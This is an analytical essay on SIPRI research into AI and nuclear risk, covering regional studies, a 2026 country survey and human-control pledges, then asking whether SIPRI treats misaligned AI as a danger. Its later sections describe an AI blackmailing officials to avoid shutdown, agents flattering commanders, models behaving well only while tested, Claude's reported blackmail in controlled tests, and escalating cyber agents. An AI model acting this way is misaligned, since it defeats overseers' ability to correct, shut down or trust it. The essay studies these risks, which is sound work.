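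Malinda Meegoda, a Sri Lankan contributor, adds that an armed group might acquire a cyberweapon and disrupt a military facility, and the targeted state might blame its neighbour. Some participants in SIPRI's Colombo workshop doubted that terrorists would use AI in this way.

Topychkanov concludes that military AI in India and Pakistan was too immature in 2020 to cause a nuclear war in the foreseeable future. The more immediate risks, in his view, were that unreliable warning systems could raise false alarms where there was no time to check them, and that a neighbour might mistake the deployment of an autonomous vehicle that can carry nuclear weapons for preparation for a surprise attack. His main recommendation is a regional dialogue on AI and nuclear risk. India and Pakistan have some agreements to build on, including one from 1988 under which they exchange lists of nuclear facilities every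 January, but none provides for verification.

### What the researchers knew by 2020

The 2020 country profiles and the regional essays describe a great deal of research, but offer little public evidence of AI in nuclear forces:

- **United States and France.** Both planned to use AI in new nuclear-capable aircraft, for navigation and for combining sensor data. Maaike Verbruggen, the Dutch contributor to Topychkanov's volume, noted that some of these aircraft would be able to fly without a crew, but that both governments intended to keep crews on nuclear missions for the time being.
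- **Russia.** Stefanovich reported that its missile forces already used elements of AI to support decisions. Researchers had also built a neural network to predict how long missile-force equipment would last, but had run its full-scale test on non-military equipment.
- **China.** Arie cited press reports of work on an AI adviser for the commanders of nuclear submarines.
- **India.** Its military AI laboratory had worked on strategic systems for about two decades, yet neither Indian author named a product directly related to nuclear forces.
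- **Pakistan.** It had an automated system for monitoring its nuclear forces, but Topychkanov could not establish who had developed it or how much AI it used.

### China, India and the United States in 2026

Saalman's February 2026 survey lists much more, including conventional systems that could support nuclear forces and some systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons.

| Country | Uses of AI that Saalman identifies | Official position on human control |
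|---|---|---|
| China | Guiding DF-26 missiles and hypersonic weapons; radars and early warning; H-6N bombers; drones and underwater vehicles | With the United States, affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024); called for human control over "relevant weapon systems" (2025) |
| India | Producing nuclear-capable missiles; processing images on Rafale aircraft; managing systems on warships, including nuclear vessels; drones | Called for human judgement and oversight of autonomous weapons (2025), with little said about nuclear weapons |
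| United States | Diagnostics for nuclear communications; maintenance and planning for B-52H bombers; managing the warhead stockpile; drones that support crewed aircraft | Promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to nuclear decisions (2022) |

These uses carry very different risks. AI in an Indian missile factory does not shorten anyone's time to decide, while an error in an early-warning radar could mislead leaders in a crisis. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of danger. The number also depends on how much each country publishes, and the United States publishes by far the most about AI and nuclear weapons, with China a distant second.

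Saalman relies heavily on technical, media and industry reports for information about the systems. She considers these reports crucial because official documents are unclear, and finds that using them allows a more even comparison of the three countries. But companies have reasons to advertise their products as AI, and a technical article may describe something that no military unit uses. Saalman's wording is sometimes cautious, as when she writes that AI "may have been" integrated into some American systems. Her list is most useful as a guide to what governments should ask one another about.

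The survey covers both sides of the rivalry between China and the United States. It leaves out Russia and Pakistan, so it cannot show whether AI is widening or narrowing the gap in the other two rivalries.

### Official promises of human control

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the commitment to some of the work done before a president decides. For conventional weapons, the US standard is "human judgement" over the use of force. Saalman points out that the two standards could cause confusion over systems that can carry either kind of weapon. She also notes that the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan puts competitiveness ahead of regulation, and that there was no official posture review in 2025 to show whether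 nuclear policy had changed.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. The agreement was narrower than the American promise because it did not expressly cover the systems that inform those decisions. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) finds that both countries still disclose little about AI in nuclear command, so outsiders cannot tell what the agreement has changed.

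China's white paper of November 2025 called for human control over "relevant weapon systems", a phrase China had used at the United Nations in 2021. This wording could cover more weapons than the Lima statement, but it does not specifically mention nuclear ones. Saalman takes the change as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and may shift. But the new wording does not by itself withdraw the Lima commitment. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, reads the white paper more hopefully. The white paper was the first to devote a chapter to governing outer space, cyberspace and AI, and Jiang expects China to take a more active part in arms control.

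Indian officials, including the government's AI task forces and envoys, have been more reluctant to discuss nuclear uses of AI at all. Retired officers do call for human oversight and confidence-building measures. Some Indian-led international AI initiatives referred to lessons from nuclear disarmament, but Saalman reports that these references are disappearing from online sources. Neither India nor China joined the 63 countries that endorsed a 2024 blueprint for the responsible military use of AI.

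## Does SIPRI treat misaligned or uncontrollable AI as a danger?

SIPRI's researchers have treated uncontrollable AI as a possible danger since 2025, but mainly in their work on civilian AI. In their nuclear research, they trace the risk from AI mostly to people who trust faulty systems, run out of time or fear what a rival has built.

Misalignment means that an AI system acts on goals its makers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or shut down a system. Misalignment can cause loss of control, for example if a system resists shutdown because it could not reach its goal once switched off. But each can also occur alone. People can still switch off many misaligned systems, and a broken radio link can prevent operators from recalling a drone that has the goals its makers intended.

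### Why the 2020 report left out general AI

In the 2020 final report, Boulanin and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how to build general AI, and that experts disagreed about whether it would ever be possible. They added that even the most optimistic researchers expected it to remain "in the realm of science fiction for the foreseeable future". Their source was an article about Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who predicted a "singularity", a takeoff in machine intelligence, by 2045. That is weak support for the claim, because 2045 was then only 25 years away. Nuclear weapon systems can last much longer than that, as the American B-52 bomber has, in service since the 1950s.

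In its summary, Boulanin's 2019 Euro-Atlantic volume more bluntly advised policymakers to worry about armed forces overlooking the limits of current AI, rather than about superintelligent systems that teach themselves to resist human control.

The 2020 report does warn of a "loss of human control", but in a different sense. Boulanin and colleagues use the phrase for North Korean systems that might malfunction or be hacked, and for commanders who have so little time that they leave decisions to machines. Their call for states to cooperate on the problems AI poses is best read the same way. They fear that a race will lead states to lower "safety and reliability standards", meaning that armed forces might use software that fails in unfamiliar conditions. Joint work on testing could also help engineers find out what goals a system has learned, though that was not its purpose.

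Two contributors to the 2019 volume, Anja Kaspersen and Chris King, came closer to the idea of uncontrollable AI. They noted that a machine-learning system can perform well on its training data and still behave unexpectedly later. They wrote that one possible result was a nuclear-armed autonomous vehicle that nobody could recall.

### Avin and Amadae on peripheral systems

In their essay in the same volume, Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae draw on the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. They examine systems on the edges of nuclear command, such as satellites that relay images, simulators on which officers test plans, and networks that bring news to officials. Deterrence requires that authorized people can always detect an attack and respond, and that unauthorized people can never launch a weapon. Machine learning threatens both requirements because it is vulnerable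 to manipulated inputs, and researchers had found no robust defence against them by 2019.

Avin and Amadae describe two attacks by country A on country B. In the first, A uses machine learning to search trade and procurement records for clues about B's nuclear computer systems. A then automates the search for software flaws in those systems and attacks through hijacked computers in a third country, disguising its traffic as normal use. In the second, A profiles B's officials, voters and potential recruits, and tests which messages weaken their support for nuclear forces. It might send accounts of nuclear accidents to cautious people and offers of other jobs to potential recruits.

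A's government chooses the goal in both cases. AI makes the attacks cheaper, faster and harder to trace but has no aims of its own. The essay's framing therefore goes further than the 2020 report's, but it considers the same kind of AI.

Its recommendations are also stricter. Avin and Amadae want states to keep machine learning and autonomy out of nuclear command and the intelligence systems that support it, though they would allow machine learning to watch for intruders in some other systems. They also want nuclear rivals to share cyber defences, since the United States would suffer if a fault or a hacker set off Russian weapons. These measures would also offer some protection against a misaligned AI, which could exploit the same weaknesses as country A.

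### A test for telling the dangers apart

One way to separate misalignment from the escalation risks in SIPRI's nuclear work is to ask whether the harm would still happen if the AI had the goals its makers intended.

SIPRI treats misaligned or uncontrollable AI as a danger in its modern version of the Petrov incident. The warning system in that scenario misreads its data, and a better-chosen goal would not have prevented the error.

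*Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) describes a scenario in which a general-purpose AI takes over critical infrastructure and blackmails officials into leaving it switched on and giving it more resources. This scenario depends on misalignment, because an AI that accepted shutdown, as its makers intended, would have no reason to do this.

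Many cases lie in between. Suppose engineers train a decision-support system by rewarding it whenever officers approve of its advice. It might learn to tell officers what they want to hear, which is not what its makers intended. It would have no hostile plan, and its bad advice could look like ordinary error, or officers might even trust it more as the advice got worse.

Both dangers therefore grow when people cannot predict a system, see how it works or judge when to trust it. Independent sensors and more time to decide help against both. Testing is less dependable against misalignment, because a capable system that could recognize a test might behave well during it and differently afterwards.

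### Two states' cyber agents

In a 2025 SIPRI essay, Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva examine AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal without constant human guidance. Older autonomous systems followed known rules, but the new agents combine large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They are harder to predict because they can respond differently to the same input.

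SIPRI researchers warn that an AI agent might act against its user's intentions or values, which they call the alignment problem. But they are more concerned that agents could cause harm together even if each one is aligned. As a precedent, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", when interactions between trading algorithms contributed to a 15-minute collapse in the US stock market.

Their most relevant example for SIPRI's nuclear research involves two states that use agents for cyber attack and defence. With some invented details, it could go as follows:

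1. State A scores its agent by how many of state B's computers it enters. A quiet method gets it into 10. An aggressive method gets it into 30 but crashes some of B's systems. The agent learns to use the aggressive method.
2. State B scores its agent by the share of intrusions it stops. Blocking them one by one stops half, while breaking into A's servers and disabling them stops 90%. B's agent learns to counter-attack.
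3. A's agent enters fewer computers when it loses servers, so it learns to attack B's defences first, and more widely.

Neither score includes the risk of war, so both agents can keep improving by their own measures while the danger grows. A could subtract points for aggressive attacks, but if B did not do the same, A's agent would be at a disadvantage. According to the paper, human oversight and procedures for managing escalation could prevent such a spiral.

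Whether this is misalignment depends on what the two governments wanted. If A's officials wanted access whatever the consequences, the agent did what they intended, and this is an ordinary conflict between states conducted through software. If they wanted access without provoking B, the agent learned the wrong goal. The essay's distinction between alignment problems and interaction problems is therefore less clear in practice than it sounds.

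The scenario could lead to the inadvertent escalation that SIPRI describes elsewhere, although it is not about nuclear weapons. A's agent might enter a network that also carries B's missile warnings, even if no official in A chose that target. B might then conclude that A was preparing a nuclear attack.

Some of the essay's evidence concerns single agents more than groups. In a passage on the unexpected behaviour of interacting agents, the essay cites controlled tests in which Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, tried to blackmail company officials while pursuing seemingly harmless business goals. These tests are better evidence that one agent can be misaligned on its own. A separate experiment, in which populations of language models developed shared social conventions without central coordination, fits the essay's argument better.

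The paper proposes secure, neutral environments where AI agents from different companies could meet for testing, and norms for how agents should treat one another. Such testing would suit commercial agents better than military ones, since a government is unlikely to hand over a secret cyber weapon. The paper also notes that governments can choose not to use agents in sensitive fields such as defence.

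The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems, funded the essay. This may help explain its focus on interactions. That October, SIPRI held a webinar on the same subject, *Governing the Peace and Security Risks of AI Agent Interactions*, with researchers from Google DeepMind and two research centres.

### Loss of control in the report on civilian AI

SIPRI and the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs produced the November 2025 report on civilian AI together, with European Union funding, and consulted more than 200 experts. The report divides risks into three kinds:

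- **Misuse**, when someone deliberately uses AI in harmful ways that its creators did not intend.
- **Accidental risks**, when the intended use of AI has unintended harmful effects.
- **Structural risks**, when AI changes society in damaging ways, for example by shifting power between states.

SIPRI classes loss of control as an accidental risk. It discusses it alongside technologies that cause harm while working as they should, such as the combustion engine, which worked so well that its widespread use fuelled global warming. The comparison partly fits, because an AI could escape control by being very capable, but an AI that blackmails its operators is not working as it should.

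Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink write that people did not consider this scenario realistic until very recently, but that advances in AI over the past few years "changed the equation". They cite the concern of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer. Besides the takeover of infrastructure, they describe an AI that manipulates public opinion so that governments or companies make choices that serve its goals. They also call the scenario "highly contested", since many in the field find it implausible and think it distracts from more urgent problems. This is still a large change from the 2020 report, which also had Boulanin as its lead author.

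During a series of dialogues, leading specialists from governments, universities, companies and civil society groups also rated their concern about three uses of AI on a scale from 0 to 5. The averages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Use of AI | Experts who answered | Experts who gave a 5 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political purposes, such as surveillance, deception and persuasion | 15 | 14 | 4.9 |
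| Cyberattacks | 15 | 9 | 4.4 |
| Physical attacks | 14 | 1 | 3.7 |

The published ratings cover only misuse, so they cannot show that experts worry more about misuse than about loss of control. The sample is also small, and the authors chose who to invite. In discussions, they found experts much more divided about accidental and structural risks.

Part of the disagreement is about forecasts. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, expected progress to slow because of limits on data, computing power and current methods. Others thought AI would continue to improve but that society would take decades to adopt it. The paper also attributes the disagreement to funding and to experts' tendency to emphasize the risks closest to their own work, though neither factor shows who is right. By some accounts, philanthropists spent $110–130 million in 2024 on research and other activities concerning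 speculative existential risks from AI.

The report recommends "responsible innovation" for all these risks, which means that developers try to foresee and prevent harm before they release a product. It argues that this approach lets people with different worries support the same measures. But the company tests it describes focus largely on misuse, such as whether a model would help someone build a weapon. To detect misalignment, testers also need to check what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful.

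### The 2026 yearbook and the nuclear papers

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026) is a chapter in SIPRI's 2026 yearbook. In its military half, "loss of human control" refers mainly to machines taking over decisions about the use of force. Governments and other organizations raised this concern, among others, when the UN secretary-general asked for their views on military AI.

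The civilian half of the yearbook chapter uses the other meaning in its account of the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI. The code directs developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks, one of which is that people could lose the ability to control, modify or shut down a model. Most major Western AI companies had signed by January 2026, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese company had signed. The yearbook chapter does not discuss misalignment.

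Bruun and colleagues also report that governments were paying less attention to catastrophic risks. France broadened the agenda of the February 2025 AI summit in Paris to cover subjects such as inclusion and sustainability. Yoshua Bengio, who had led an international scientific report on AI safety, did not get to present its conclusions in the official programme. Some participants considered this a retreat from safety, while others welcomed the attention to problems AI was already causing.

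The chapter describes a clear separation between UN talks on military AI and those on civilian AI. The UN's new scientific panel on AI, for example, covers only non-military uses. A general-purpose model that escaped control inside a military system could therefore be left out of both sets of talks.

SIPRI's own research has a similar gap. The main arguments in its 2024–26 papers on AI and nuclear weapons concern unreliable output, cyberattacks, shorter decision times and officers who cannot exercise proper judgement. None of these requires an AI with unintended goals.

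### Is SIPRI's emphasis justified?

SIPRI has good reasons to concentrate on people and states. A faulty warning system could contribute to a nuclear war without any breakthrough in AI, and there is little public evidence that general-purpose models are used in nuclear command. Governments are also the ones that can lower alert levels, set up hotlines and sign treaties. Military officials might take SIPRI less seriously if its advice depended on disputed forecasts. Some of its proposals would also help whether or not AI is misaligned. For example, leaders with secure forces can wait when they get a doubtful warning, whatever its cause.

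But the decision to leave out general AI was based on a forecast, and AI has advanced quickly since. Even the 2025 essay on agents described them as limited to fairly simple tasks, such as booking flights and reviewing literature. It cited an estimate from *Measuring AI ability to complete long tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, that the length of software tasks agents could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the length grows about 3.3-fold a year, so any description of what agents can do soon goes out of date.

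METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long those tasks take skilled people. That length was about an hour in March 2025. At the essay's pace, it would reach about seven hours by November 2026, and within a decade agents could complete many software tasks that take people days or weeks. These figures describe what a model can do and do not measure its goals, and a model that succeeds half the time is far too unreliable for nuclear command. Still, an agent that can work on its own for longer has more opportunity to do something its users did not intend before anyone checks.

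General-purpose models are also moving closer to military use. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink note that OpenAI, Google and Meta are no longer reluctant to take military contracts. If such a model advised nuclear commanders and was misaligned, requiring a human to approve every launch might offer little protection, because the model could influence which facts that person saw. A misaligned AI outside the armed forces could also try the two attacks that Avin and Amadae describe, without a government acting as country A.

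Uncertainty does not justify leaving these cases out. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues called the crisis near Murmansk a remote possibility but still worked through it step by step to see where people could stop it. They could do the same for a decision-support system that has learned to seek officers' approval.
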